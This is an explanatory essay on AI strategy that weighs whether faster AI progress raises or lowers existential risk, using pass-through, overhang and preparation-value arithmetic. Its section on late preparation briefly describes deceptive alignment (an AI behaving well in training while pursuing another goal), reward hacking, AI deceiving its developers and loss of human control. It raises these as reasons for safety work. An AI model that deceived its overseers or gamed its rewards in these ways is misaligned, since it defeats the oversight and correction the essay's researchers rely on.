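# Whether faster AI progress, now or later, raises or lowers overall risk

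## What "faster" and "risk" mean in this question

Many artificial intelligence (AI) researchers think a future AI system could cause a catastrophe that people could not stop, possibly even human extinction. The main concern is alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers intend. Present methods are imperfect, and nobody knows how well they will work on systems far more capable than people. Slower progress seems safer because it leaves more time to work on the problem.

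Some people who share the worry reject that conclusion. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that many at the company thought the safest combination was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's name for AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Altman's claim was that it would be safer for AGI to come soon and improve gradually than to come late and improve quickly. Critics reply that every speed-up (anything that makes AI reach a given level of ability sooner than it otherwise would) reduces the time the world needs to prepare. The two sides disagree partly about facts and partly because people use "faster" to mean at least three different things.

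### Three imagined histories

"Faster" can mean that the arrival date, when AI able to cause a catastrophe beyond human control first exists, moves closer. It can also mean that people see impressive abilities sooner, whether or not the arrival date moves. Or it can mean that the final stretch is short, with AI going from useful to dangerous in weeks instead of years. Writers on the subject call this stretch the takeoff. It runs from AI that automates AI research to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything.

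Three imagined histories show how these meanings differ. In each, today's AI scores 0 and AI at the arrival date scores 100. In the first, ability climbs steadily and reaches 100 in year 10. In the second, ability barely changes until year 8, then rises sharply and also reaches 100 in year 10. In the third, ability climbs steadily but more quickly, and reaches 100 in year 8.

| | Steady, ten years | Late jump | Steady, eight years |
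|---|---|---|---|
| Ability in year 4 | 40 | 0 | 50 |
| Ability in year 8 | 80 | 0 | 100 |
| Ability in year 9 | 90 | 50 | – |
| Ability in year 10 | 100 | 100 | – |
| Years spent below 50 | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| Years spent above 50 | 5 | 1 | 4 |

If AI is the only danger that counts, the steady ten-year climb is the best of these paths. It takes as long as the late jump but gives people five years with systems at least halfway to dangerous, instead of one. It also gives them more total time, and more time with such systems, than the eight-year climb. Choosing between the late jump and the eight-year climb is harder, because the late jump allows two more years in total but the eight-year climb allows three more years to study such systems.

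That choice depends on how much more a year of preparation close to the arrival date is worth than a year now. If each year below the halfway mark counts as 1 unit of preparation and each year above it counts as *r* units, the late jump yields 9 + *r* units and the eight-year climb yields 4 + 4*r*. The totals are equal at *r* = 5/3, so the earlier arrival is safer if a late year is worth more than about 1.7 early years. The halfway mark is arbitrary, and another mark would give another threshold, but most of the disagreement depends on some threshold of this kind.

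People disagree widely about the value of *r*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that keeping a vastly capable AI under control depends on foresight and theoretical insight, with trial and error playing a small part. Nobody can get direct experience of runaway AI progress until it is too late to use it. On that view, a year of hard thinking is worth about the same whenever it happens, and the late jump looks tolerable. Altman, in the same OpenAI essay, wanted the company to release weaker systems and learn from experience with them, so that the world would have more than one chance to get things right.

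They also disagree about which history an early speed-up would bring about. If someone speeds up visible progress in year 3 of the late-jump history and the arrival date stays at year 10, the late jump becomes something like the steady ten-year climb, and everyone is better off. But the speed-up might instead bring the jump forward to year 6 and arrival to year 8, which is worse than any column of the table.

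This could happen with computer chips. Bostrom reasoned that when chips improve quickly, programmers have less time to exploit each generation, so a takeoff is likely to begin with far more computing power than it needs. This surplus is an example of an overhang, which is a stock of unused chips, ideas, money or unnoticed ability that can turn into sudden progress once someone uses it. Faster chips would therefore make advanced AI arrive sooner and also speed up the final stretch of progress, and Bostrom tentatively judged them undesirable. Altman also feared an overhang, but his answer was to reach AGI early, before the surplus had grown.

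A steep final stretch worries people because control takes time. In AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* (2024), Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart compare the problem to a car's stopping distance, because perfect brakes don't help if the driver has no time to react. They also list objections, including that AI will probably speed up the detection of dangers and the response to them, as well as the dangers themselves.

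The objection is strong because only relative speed matters. Bostrom illustrated this with an imaginary "universal accelerator" that speeds up everything. It would not change the outcome, just as playing a film at double speed doesn't change the ending. Changing the speed of one process relative to another can change the outcome. This is the basis for the principle of differential technological development, which calls for slowing down dangerous technologies, especially those that threaten humanity's survival, and speeding up the ones that protect against such threats. Scientists often object that such steering is futile because somebody will build whatever can be built. Bostrom answered that even if every important technology eventually arrives, it still matters when it arrives, who builds it and in what circumstances.

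### State risk, step risk and hazard

Speed affects state risks and step risks differently. A state risk builds up with the time spent in a given situation. Bostrom's example is a soldier with his head above the parapet, who is more likely to be hit by a sniper the longer he keeps it there. For humanity, the usual example is an asteroid. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* says that a collision by 2030 is more likely than a collision by 2029 if nobody learns to deflect the asteroid. A step risk comes from moving to a new situation, however long the move takes. Bostrom's example is a minefield, where running across twice as fast does not halve the danger.

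The natural measure of a state risk is its hazard, the chance that disaster strikes in a given month if it has not struck already. Small hazards add up. With a hazard of 0.01 a month, the chance of disaster within a year is

1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 0.11, or about 11 percent.

The answer is slightly under 12 percent because a disaster can happen in a later month only if the earlier months passed without one. Over ten years at the same hazard, the chance of disaster is about 70 percent.

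A step risk of 11 percent, by contrast, stays at 11 percent whether the transition takes a week or a year, and only preparation lowers it. So moving faster reduces state risks, while delay reduces a step risk if someone uses the time to prepare. Bostrom thought state risks were fairly low when he wrote, and concluded that the speed of development matters mainly because it affects how well prepared humanity is when it reaches the dangerous steps.

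Most writers treat the creation of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best human minds in practically every field, as a step risk. Bostrom said only that it might be one if the takeoff was fast, and he compared takeoffs of twenty milliseconds and twenty hours. A takeoff of a year or two carries both kinds of risk, because each month with very capable, half-understood systems adds some danger. If that monthly risk is 1 percent, the total is about 11 percent over twelve months and 21 percent over twenty-four. If people use the extra year to reduce the monthly risk to 0.4 percent, the twenty-four-month total falls to about 9 percent. On these figures, the longer takeoff is safer only if it cuts the monthly risk by more than half.

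### Risk from AI and total risk

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (Stephen McAleese, 2022) defines total existential risk as the cumulative probability, over time, of an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or something comparably final. Dangerous AI is one of several threats that contribute to this total, and AI that turned out well could remove many of the others. It might find ways to deflect asteroids, stop pandemics or keep other new technologies from doing harm. AI arriving earlier could therefore raise the risk from AI and still lower total risk.

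*Differential Technological Development: Some Early Thinking*, from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, was an early attempt to quantify the trade-off. It uses a survey from a 2008 conference on global catastrophes, at which the median participant put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19 percent, with 5 of those percentage points coming from AI. The other 14 points, spread evenly over the years from 2015 to 2100, come to about 0.16 of a point per year. If safe AI would make those other dangers negligible, getting it a year sooner would avoid 0.16 of a point of risk. The speed-up would then raise overall risk only if it added more than 0.16 of a point to the risk from AI, an increase of about a thirtieth. If twenty more years of safety research would halve the risk from AI, as the paper then supposes, losing a year of research would add 0.125 of a point, and the speed-up would slightly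 reduce overall risk.

McAleese's guesses were more pessimistic about AI and more optimistic about research. He guessed that the risk would have been 50 percent if superintelligence had appeared in 2022, and that each further year of alignment work would lower it by about one percentage point. That reduction far exceeds the risk added by natural dangers alone, which is 0.0001 of a point a year on the estimate he borrowed. It also exceeds Open Philanthropy's 0.16, so delay would lower overall risk on either figure. The two calculations therefore differ because of how much they assume a year of preparation reduces the risk from AI, and both authors were guessing at that number.

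Even assuming a fixed yearly danger from everything else is crude, as the Open Philanthropy researcher acknowledged, because some dangers do not exist yet. If a hazardous form of nanotechnology would arrive in 2060 and advanced AI in 2050, bringing AI forward to 2045 does not reduce the danger from nanotechnology, because AI would have come first anyway. Bostrom had made the related point that superintelligence could protect people from nanotechnology but not vice versa, so their order of arrival may matter more than the dates.

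There is also an argument that state risks are larger than they look. In *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading guide to Bostrom's book, Kenzi Amodei notes that astronomers can detect something like 10²² stars but have found no sign of a civilisation that spread out from any of them, so something must make such civilisations extremely rare. A runaway AI would probably be as visible from afar as the species that built it. So if whatever stops civilisations still lies ahead of humanity, it is probably not runaway AI, and other dangers deserve more weight. The argument has a large gap, since the obstacle may be the origin of life, which humanity has already passed.

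### How the question developed

The argument for hurrying towards a dangerous technology in order to be ready for it is older than the current AI industry. Bostrom's 2014 book sets out a version that he found in Eric Drexler's writing on nanotechnology. According to this argument, serious preparation begins only once a large research effort is under way, because only then does society take the danger seriously. An effort that starts early takes longer to succeed, because the tools are still primitive, and this leaves more time for serious preparation. Bostrom did not endorse the argument. He classed it with arguments that try to get a better response from people by playing on their biases than by telling them the truth, and he doubted that anyone could predict the results or that the practice was honest.

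In 2023 the dispute moved to safety research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. RLHF had helped make ChatGPT a success. Paul Christiano, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI, defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, and readers argued with him at length over how much it had sped up AI progress. The AI safety company Conjecture responded with the essay *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*.

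In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development (reprinted in Jack Clark's *Import AI 467*). Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted the means to slow down later and were not asking for an immediate slowdown. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considers the interests of people now alive and concludes that even a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting for them.

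### Four premises

The case for early speed, in the form that Altman and Christiano gave it, depends on four premises.

If AI gets a year ahead of schedule today, the arrival date comes forward by less than a year, because building chip factories, raising investment and training researchers still take time. The pass-through, *p*, is the number of years the arrival date comes forward for each year of speed-up. If *p* is 0.5, a one-year speed-up brings the arrival date forward by only six months, because slower progress later offsets the rest. If *p* were 1, the arrival date would come forward by the full year.

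The time regained must also be worth more than the time lost, which is a claim about *r*. That might be true of experiments on AI systems but not of slow work such as negotiating treaties or training a generation of specialists.

Faster progress could also lower risk by being more visible, but only if it draws attention from governments, researchers and voters, and that attention produces something useful. It could just as easily attract money and rivals.

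The last premise is that going fast now leaves people able to go slowly later, when slowing down matters more. A company might hope that its lead (the time a rival would need to catch up if the company stopped) will let it slow down, or governments might agree on a common pace. If neither happens, progress stays fast after the early speed-up.

Someone who worries mostly about dangers other than AI, or about people who will die of ordinary causes in the meantime, could favour an early arrival date even if all four premises were false.

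## Whether faster progress now means slower progress later

The case for early speed starts with the claim that "faster AI progress now tends to lead to slower AI progress later", as Paul Christiano wrote in 2023 in the discussion under Conjecture's essay. He was confident about the direction of the effect but much less sure of its size. As a plausible guess, he suggested that making AI look a year more advanced than it otherwise would brings the arrival date forward by only half a year.

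Christiano thought faster progress in 2023 was probably harmful on balance, but less harmful than it looked, because slower progress later would make up for some of the lost time.

### Where the other half-year goes

Christiano's guess amounts to a pass-through of 0.5. Suppose a company releases in 2027 a model that would otherwise have come out in 2029, and the arrival date moves from 2036 to 2035. Then

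p = (2036 − 2035) / (2029 − 2027) = 0.5.

The world has one year less in total. But eight years now separate the release of that model from the arrival date, where there would have been seven. In general, a speed-up of *s* years shortens the time before a given level of ability by *s* and lengthens the time after it by (1 − *p*)*s*. If a late year is worth *r* early years, the trade breaks even at

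r = 1 / (1 − p).

If *p* is 0.5, a late year must be worth two early years for the speed-up to break even, which matches Christiano's own calculation. If *p* is 0.8, a late year must be worth five early years. If *p* is 1, the speed-up gains no time later, so it only reduces preparation time.

Christiano pointed to the time companies need to build products, as well as the slow growth of investment, chip supply and the workforce. Getting impressive AI a year earlier speeds up all of these, but by less than a year.

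In the same discussion, he also guessed that AI research accounts for less than 30 percent of everything that brings the arrival date closer. The rest includes chips, experience with products and a growing workforce. If he is right, a discovery worth a full year of research that sped up nothing else would bring the arrival date forward by less than four months.

Easy gains also run out. Christiano imagined that someone had built GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, in 2010, and guessed that the field would then have reached the level of early 2023 in about 2018. After that, progress would have been slower than it really was, because researchers would already have made the obvious improvements and training runs would already have been larger. On these guesses, a ten-year head start shrinks to five years by the time AI reaches the 2023 level, which again gives a pass-through of 0.5. Both estimates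 come from Christiano's intuition, so neither independently confirms the other.

### Why compounding does not settle it

Conjecture argued that early gains compound. Its essay included a graph of exponential growth in which a small early increase makes the first lethal AI arrive much sooner. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who had worked at DeepMind, replied that the increase on the graph was not small, because it equaled the progress the whole field would make in a third to a half of the time remaining.

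Shah's general point, in the LessWrong copy of the Conjecture discussion, was that exponentials are "memoryless". If the rate of progress depends only on how capable AI already is, a field that jumps to next year's level carries on from there and reaches every later milestone exactly a year early. The same is true of any other growth curve that meets this condition, however steep, so *p* is exactly 1 in all these cases.

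In an example from Conjecture, a discovery attracts an extra $2 billion of investment, which grows by 20 percent a year to about $12 billion after ten years. If the field already had $100 billion growing at the same rate, the discovery would put it 2 percent ahead, a lead that ordinary growth would have produced in about six weeks. Ten years later, the totals would be $632 billion with the discovery and $619 billion without it. The dollar gap would have grown sixfold, but the lead would still be 2 percent, or six weeks.

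So compounding alone gives a pass-through of 1. *p* is lower only if progress depends on the date as well as on current ability, as when a chip factory opens on schedule regardless of what the latest model can do. It is higher than 1 only if the speed-up attracts more money or talent than the same advance would have attracted on time. Conjecture worried about the extra attention and investment that impressive systems attract. Christiano's half-year already includes some of that effect, but he gave no calculation, and a speed-up that started a race between large companies could have a much larger effect.

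### Four kinds of overhang

Overhangs affect pass-through because they let a field that has fallen behind catch up. If people slow AI down while some useful stock keeps growing, faster progress later cancels part of the delay. People use "overhang" for at least four different stocks.

Chips are the most familiar example of a resource that could build up during a pause. Suppose governments ban larger training runs for three years while chipmakers carry on as before. In a comment on *Against argument from overhang risk*, a reader supposed that each new generation of Nvidia's graphics cards would be four times as good as the last. If three generations came out during the pause, the same money would then buy 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times as much computing power. A lab could skip several sizes of model that nobody had studied. The reader was answering a claim that a recent chip shortage was strong evidence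 against any such jump. A shortage does show that little hardware is idle today, but not how much would pile up in three years if factories kept running.

The effect can be large in models. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates that a rival would need 12 months to reach a frozen frontier at the start of a pause, but only 5.74 months after two years of it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) assumes that computing power quadruples every year, so if a lab waits a year, the share of its chips it needs to repeat its original path falls from half to an eighth. Both models assume that the supply of chips keeps growing at the same rate during the pause.

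New algorithms can cause a jump in AI capabilities without any new chips. *Computing Overhang*, a LessWrong reference page, defines the term as a situation in which new algorithms can use existing computing power far more efficiently than before. The number of AI systems running may jump as well as their ability. One reader of an AI Impacts post on overhang guessed that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 chips but could run it on about eight. If so, the chips that trained the model could run more than a thousand copies of it the next day. A rule that limits the size of training runs could also lead to a jump when it ends, because researchers may have collected many small improvements that nobody had yet combined in a large model.

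Room to increase spending is a third reserve. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano argued that anyone who slows the growth of training runs now should expect faster growth later, from a lower starting point. He thought it significantly better if the training run that produces transformative AI (AI that changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did) costs $10 billion rather than $1 billion. Suppose no one could raise more than $100 billion. A company that reached a dangerous level of capability with a $1 billion run could still quickly scale up a hundredfold. If the run cost $10 billion, the company could scale up only tenfold, and each further step would be hard to finance. More expensive runs therefore slow the final stretch, but getting there requires using the reserve early, which may make transformative AI arrive sooner. The argument also weakens as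 spending approaches the limit, because less of the reserve is left.

The last kind is ability that people have not noticed. Christiano thought that without RLHF, people would underestimate AI systems for longer and the correction would be more abrupt. He attributed ChatGPT's impact to a large gap between what the public thought language models could do and what they could actually do. If ChatGPT had not closed that gap, he thought, the release of GPT-4 probably would have. This kind of jump changes people's beliefs first and AI itself later, as money and talent follow.

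Conjecture objected that nobody can draw a clear line between removing an overhang and discovering a new ability. Anyone who shows that an existing model can do something surprising also makes AI more capable in practice. Shah answered that this was Christiano's point, since the discovery leaves less to discover later. Both effects are real, and which is larger depends on what happens next.

Another participant in the discussion described a case in which closing an overhang is plainly good. In this hypothetical, pressing a button instantly completes half of the research still needed for dangerous AI, and progress then stops for as long as that research would have taken. It later resumes on its original path, with no extra money or insights. People get years with more capable systems and the arrival date doesn't change, so *p* is zero. At the other extreme, an overhang might be the only thing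 still preventing dangerous AI, and closing it would bring the arrival date forward to today. The participant thought that most real cases were closer to the harmful end than Christiano allowed, but offered no evidence.

### Ideas that someone would soon find anyway

Christiano distinguished between kinds of speed-up. He considered "nobody has thought of RLHF" or "nobody has thought of chain of thought" (having a model write out intermediate steps before it answers) particularly bad reasons for progress to be slow. Both ideas are fairly obvious once models are good enough, and neither needs a factory or ten years of training. A field that misses one of them can find it quickly later, or go straight to a better version. The delay then ends in a sudden improvement, when models are stronger and surprises are more dangerous.

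Conjecture used chain of thought as its main example and drew the opposite lesson. According to its essay, a small circle of people around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game built on language models, knew the technique for a few years before it became public. AI companies then began training models to use it. Conjecture concluded that the delay before the technique became public had drastically slowed progress.

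Christiano doubted this history. In his view, chain of thought became popular at about the time models became good enough to benefit from it, and anyone who wanted a model to do mathematics would have tried it. Researchers inside the companies had discussed it many times. He thought the delay had almost no effect on the arrival date, and that any effect came from slower growth in investment. Conjecture replied that Google had used chain of thought in PaLM, its most powerful model at the time, and that the technique made AI more useful to customers and more impressive to investors.

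Later developments support Conjecture's view that the technique is important. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, and DeepSeek's R1, released in 2025, owed much of their ability to long chains of thought trained with reinforcement learning. But o1 came more than two years after chain of thought became public. If the field had lacked only the idea, such models should have appeared sooner. That fits Christiano's view that a few years of obscurity delayed the field only slightly.

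### Whether the path was fixed

Christiano's argument assumes that the field would have ended up in roughly the same place anyway. In another exchange, under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he said he thinks fundamentals matter more, and accidents less, than his critics believe. If cheap chips and plentiful data were going to produce large language models regardless of what any one group did, an early push only changes when they arrive.

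Conjecture regarded the present approach, in which companies train ever larger general-purpose language models, as a historical accident. The field might have kept using symbolic programs, whose rules people can read, or might have divided problems into parts for smaller networks to solve. Conjecture thought these approaches would have been safer, though it also named others that would have been worse. In its view, the field took its present approach because GPT-2 and GPT-3 drew attention to the power of scale.

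If that is right, *p* for those two models could be far above 1. A publication that put the field a year ahead might have brought the arrival date forward by decades by moving everyone to a faster approach, though nobody can rerun history to check. The objection is weaker against speed-ups today, because the industry has already committed to large models and another year of progress on them would not change the approach.

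A researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the history and future of technological progress, brought some data to the same discussion. The group had compared two simple models. In one, an underlying trend depends only on time, and each new technology lands somewhere near the trend. If the trend for the quality of a technology is

G(t) = G₀ exp(At),

then an unusually good product this year tells people almost nothing about ten years from now. Pass-through is zero, because later products return to the line. In the other model there is no line to return to. Advances come at random times, each improves the technology by a random percentage, and a large one leaves everything after it permanently further ahead. Pass-through is then 1 on average.

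The researcher's best guess lay between the two. Christiano's result would follow if inventors draw advances from a limited supply, so that each one they find leaves fewer for later. But in the group's data on AI and other technologies, large advances seemed not to affect the percentage rate of progress afterwards, which supports a pass-through near 1. The researcher still thought Christiano was probably right, and called the work very preliminary. The dataset was small and probably incomplete, nobody had done rigorous statistics, and most of the trends were exponential, so technologies nearing their limits might behave differently. The data are therefore only weak evidence against the idea that progress automatically slows after a leap.

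### What happens when computing power slows

If AI progress depends on computing power, as Christiano's argument partly assumes, it should slow when growth in computing power slows. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model to estimate the size of this effect. It measures AI ability by time horizon, a metric from the evaluation group METR. An AI agent has a time horizon of one hour if it succeeds half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The time horizon of the best agents doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while the computing power used for research and training also grew at a steady exponential rate.

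In their model, time horizon depends on *A* × *C*, where *C* is the computing power used for training and *A* is how efficiently the algorithms use it. Algorithms improve at the rate

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ,

where *E* is the computing power available for experiments. The exponent λ determines how much extra experiments help, and β determines how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *E* grows steadily, *A* soon settles into growing at λ/β times the rate of *E*. So algorithms follow the chips too, and if computing power grows half as fast, so does time horizon.

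Whitfill and colleagues based a forecast on OpenAI's projections of its spending, under which computing power grows at about its usual rate until around 2028 and then more slowly. In their forecast, the slowdown delays the date when agents complete month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. They offered the scenario mainly as an illustration, and nobody can check it yet because the projected slowdown has not begun.

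They did test one of the model's assumptions. Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 each come in several sizes, trained with nearly the same algorithms. If the model is right, a given percentage increase in training computation should lengthen the time horizon by a fixed percentage. A single slope fitted both families well, accounting for about 91 percent of the variation, or 95 percent after a correction for inefficient combinations of model size and data. But the largest models fell slightly below the line. If that shortfall is real, the delays get longer, and week-long tasks are delayed by seven years instead of two.

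The model's equation for algorithms also matters for pass-through, because it determines how long an early discovery keeps a field ahead. If λ and β both equal 1 and computing power doubles every six months, algorithms also double in efficiency every six months, and the product *A* × *C* doubles every three. A discovery that doubles *A* overnight therefore puts the field three months ahead. But it adds a fixed amount to *A*, which matters less and less as later improvements get larger.

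| Time from discovery to arrival date | Algorithmic efficiency compared with the original path | How much earlier dangerous AI arrives | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 times | 3.0 months | 1.00 |
| 6 months | 1.50 times | 1.8 months | 0.58 |
| 1 year | 1.25 times | 1.0 month | 0.32 |
| 2 years | 1.06 times | 0.3 months | 0.09 |

In the same model, though, if the whole supply of computing power runs a year ahead of schedule and stays there, algorithms also end up a year ahead, and *p* is 1. So a clever idea several years before the arrival date hardly changes that date, while an early boom in chip production brings it forward by almost all the time gained. This is close to Christiano's distinction between ideas that people find quickly and advances with long lead times. The gain from a discovery also takes time to be offset, so a discovery shortly before the arrival date brings it forward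 by nearly all the time gained.

All of this depends on computing power being the bottleneck. Whitfill and colleagues explicitly rule out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster without more chips. When they let human researchers contribute, halving growth in computing power still cut time-horizon growth by about 45 percent. But if AI systems do the research and each improvement makes them better at finding the next, the lead from an early discovery may persist in full or even grow, in which case the low values in the table would be badly wrong.

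*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives another reason to think that algorithmic progress depends on chips. Researchers usually measure this progress as a yearly rate, but some innovations save a larger share of computation the bigger the model. According to the paper's extrapolations, two such innovations could account for most of the gains between 2017 and 2023. One was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to transformers, the design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Since training budgets grew about fourfold a year, much of the measured progress may have come from applying a few ideas at larger and larger scale rather than from a stream of new ones. That part of the progress would stop if budgets stopped growing.

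Algorithmic progress might not stop for good if computing power stayed scarce. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected to do large runs. Years of scarcity would give them a reason to look for methods that work well in small runs, as university groups already do. A slowdown in chips would then partly correct itself, and the pass-through of a speed-up in chips would be less than 1.

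Evidence on how much computing power inventors need supports this possibility. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 innovations used in the initial training of two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He estimated how much computation the inventors of each innovation used for the paper that introduced it. The inventors of the transformer trained all their models on one machine with eight graphics chips. Nine of the 36 innovations took negligible computation, usually because they were faster ways to do mathematically identical work.

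Barnett then asked which innovations would have been possible under a legal limit on computing power. Even if no project could have used more computation than OpenAI needed to train GPT-2 in 2019, or owned more than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, researchers could still have produced about half of the innovations. He concluded that only very tight limits would slow algorithmic progress dramatically. However, among innovations that needed a significant amount of computation, the amount grew by a factor of about two and a half each year. If that growth continues to 2028, limits of around a thousand H100s might start to restrict research.

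Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments, later tests at large scale, everything that companies keep secret, and techniques that developers apply after the initial training, such as RLHF. He also counted innovations without measuring how much each one helped, so losing half of them could reduce progress by far more or far less than half. The transformer shows how his result and the dependence on scale can both be true. Its inventors needed only eight chips, but most of its benefit came when companies used it in enormous models. A limit on training runs might therefore create an algorithmic overhang, in which good ideas accumulate but no one can use them fully.

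### Technologies that something held back

A pause is the opposite of a speed-up, so the history of other technologies offers another test. In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), Zach Stein-Perlman described two extremes. When a pause ends, AI companies might catch up to where they would have been without it, or they might resume at the old rate and stay behind by the length of the pause. Complete catch-up corresponds to a pass-through of 0, and no catch-up to 1.

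Stein-Perlman thought the truth was somewhere in the middle but did not know where. He gave reasons why complete catch-up is unlikely. A company learns from each large training run how to do a larger one. Better AI also brings in revenue, investors, staff and useful data, and helps with the research itself. A company that pauses misses these benefits, and extra chips at the end of the pause don't replace them.

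In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger's short answer to the title question was "No." He looked through several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where a steady trend was followed by a pause with an outside cause, then by rapid growth back to the trend.

The closest case was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other uses, and did not resume in earnest until 1963. Engines kept improving in the meantime. The armed forces had jet engines first, and private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record. Speeds then rose very quickly for two years, but did not quite reach the old trend before progress paused again. Few people had much money to spend on the record, so the case may be a poor guide to an industry as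 large as AI.

The capacity of optical cables stalled because the next design needed three separate changes to work together. It then jumped back to its trend, which looked more like an overhang on the graph. Particle accelerators stopped and started for similar reasons. Because these delays came from the technology itself, neither case shows what happens when a government lifts a ban.

Prohibition in the United States was a complete ban that lasted from 1920 to 1933. Industrial methods improved in those years and other countries kept making alcohol, so American producers might have restarted with much lower costs. Heninger found no usable price data, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become cheap.

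Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* also discussed the United States navy between the world wars. Something like catch-up may have occurred there, but not in the other great powers' navies, and fleet size depends more on international tension than on shipbuilding technology. Heninger still thought that overhang is uncommon.

He suggested several explanations. Governments rarely lift a ban completely. For example, American scientists stopped all work on recombinant DNA in 1974 and later resumed it under strict guidelines. A ban also drives away investors and students, who may not come back when it ends. And a pause can reduce demand for the technology that is supposed to accumulate during it. Makers of jet engines did not need racing drivers as customers, but AI companies are among the most important buyers of advanced chips, so chips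 would probably improve more slowly if AI development stopped.

A reader replied on the AI Impacts blog that AI might still differ from many other technologies, because its bottleneck may be computing power rather than research on the technology itself, and computing power will keep getting cheaper with or without a pause. This is most plausible for a short pause, when chipmakers would finish the designs and factories they had already paid for. Heninger's point about demand should matter more over a longer pause. Chipmakers' dependence on demand also raises the pass-through of a speed-up, because a more impressive model today leads companies to order more chips and chipmakers to build more factories.

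Very few technologies have been completely banned and then had the ban completely lifted, so the lack of historical examples may mean only that such cases are rare. A pause and a speed-up are also not exact opposites. A pause can scatter a skilled workforce, but researchers won't forget ideas they have already published. Still, the historical record gives little support to the belief that a delayed technology will catch up to where it would have been.

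### A range for pass-through

Nobody has measured *p* for AI, and it differs greatly between speed-ups. For an obvious idea that arrives early, several years before dangerous AI, a value between 0 and 0.3 is reasonable. For a lasting increase in chip production or investment, *p* is probably close to 1. Most real speed-ups combine the two, since a better model both introduces ideas and encourages more spending.

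For such a broad speed-up, the evidence is consistent with a *p* of about 0.3 to 1. Christiano's 0.5 is within that range, but the evidence doesn't specifically support it. The preliminary data from AI Impacts and the scarcity of catch-up in other technologies favour the upper half. Values above 1 are possible if a speed-up starts a race or moves the field onto a faster path, as Conjecture believes GPT-2 and GPT-3 did. Whatever *p* was in 2023, it rises as the arrival date gets closer, because there is less time for slower progress to offset the speed-up.

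These differences affect whether an early speed-up helps. For it to break even, a late year of preparation has to be worth 1.4 early years if the pass-through is 0.3, and ten if it is 0.9.

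## When a month of preparation is worth most

In 2023 Christiano guessed that most of the safety community's work was at most a tenth as valuable as work done shortly before dangerous AI arrives, though he thought the average gap was smaller. The opposing view is that some preparation takes many years, and that the last months before dangerous AI arrives are themselves dangerous.

### Why late work might count for more

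Some failures appear only in capable systems. Nobody can study how an AI deceives its developers until an AI can deceive them. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano predicted that most effective safety work would come from people working with systems close to posing a real risk. Such systems can show reward hacking (getting high scores in ways the developers did not intend) and deceptive alignment (behaving well in training while pursuing some other goal). Researchers who have only weaker systems must guess what these failures will look like.

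Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, made a similar argument with hindsight in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that slowing AI down made little sense in 2023 because it was unclear what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently on their own and were not capable of much deception, cheating or hacking, so studying their alignment felt to him like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He called today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thought an extra year or two with them could greatly reduce the risk. He has an interest in the conclusion about 2023, since his company was building new models then.

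Late work also has more people and money behind it. Christiano expected spending on safety to grow greatly as the danger became more immediate. Spending on making AI more capable grows too, but his estimate of the pass-through already included that growth.

AI systems may also do much of the safety research themselves. Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will solve the problem while they are rapidly improving AI. If they can, a month of research then might achieve more than years today. But an AI that is good at research in general may be less useful for safety research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #194*, reported that GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's strongest models, underperforms on safety research tasks.

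### The break-even rule

A one-year speed-up costs one early year of preparation and returns 1 − *p* late years, each worth *r* early ones. Its net effect, in early years, is

(1 − p) × r − 1.

The table shows the result for three values of *p*, along with the *r* at which the effect is zero.

| Pass-through (*p*) | Late time returned | *r* needed to break even | Net effect if *r* = 2 | Net effect if *r* = 10 |
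|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 years | 1.25 | +0.6 | +7 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 years | 2 | 0 | +4 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 years | 5 | −0.6 | +1 |

If Christiano's factor of ten applied to all preparation, a speed-up would help at any pass-through below 0.9. But the rule assumes that all the returned time comes at the end. Slower progress after a speed-up is more likely to spread that time over the whole remaining path, including years when preparation is worth only a little more than it is now.

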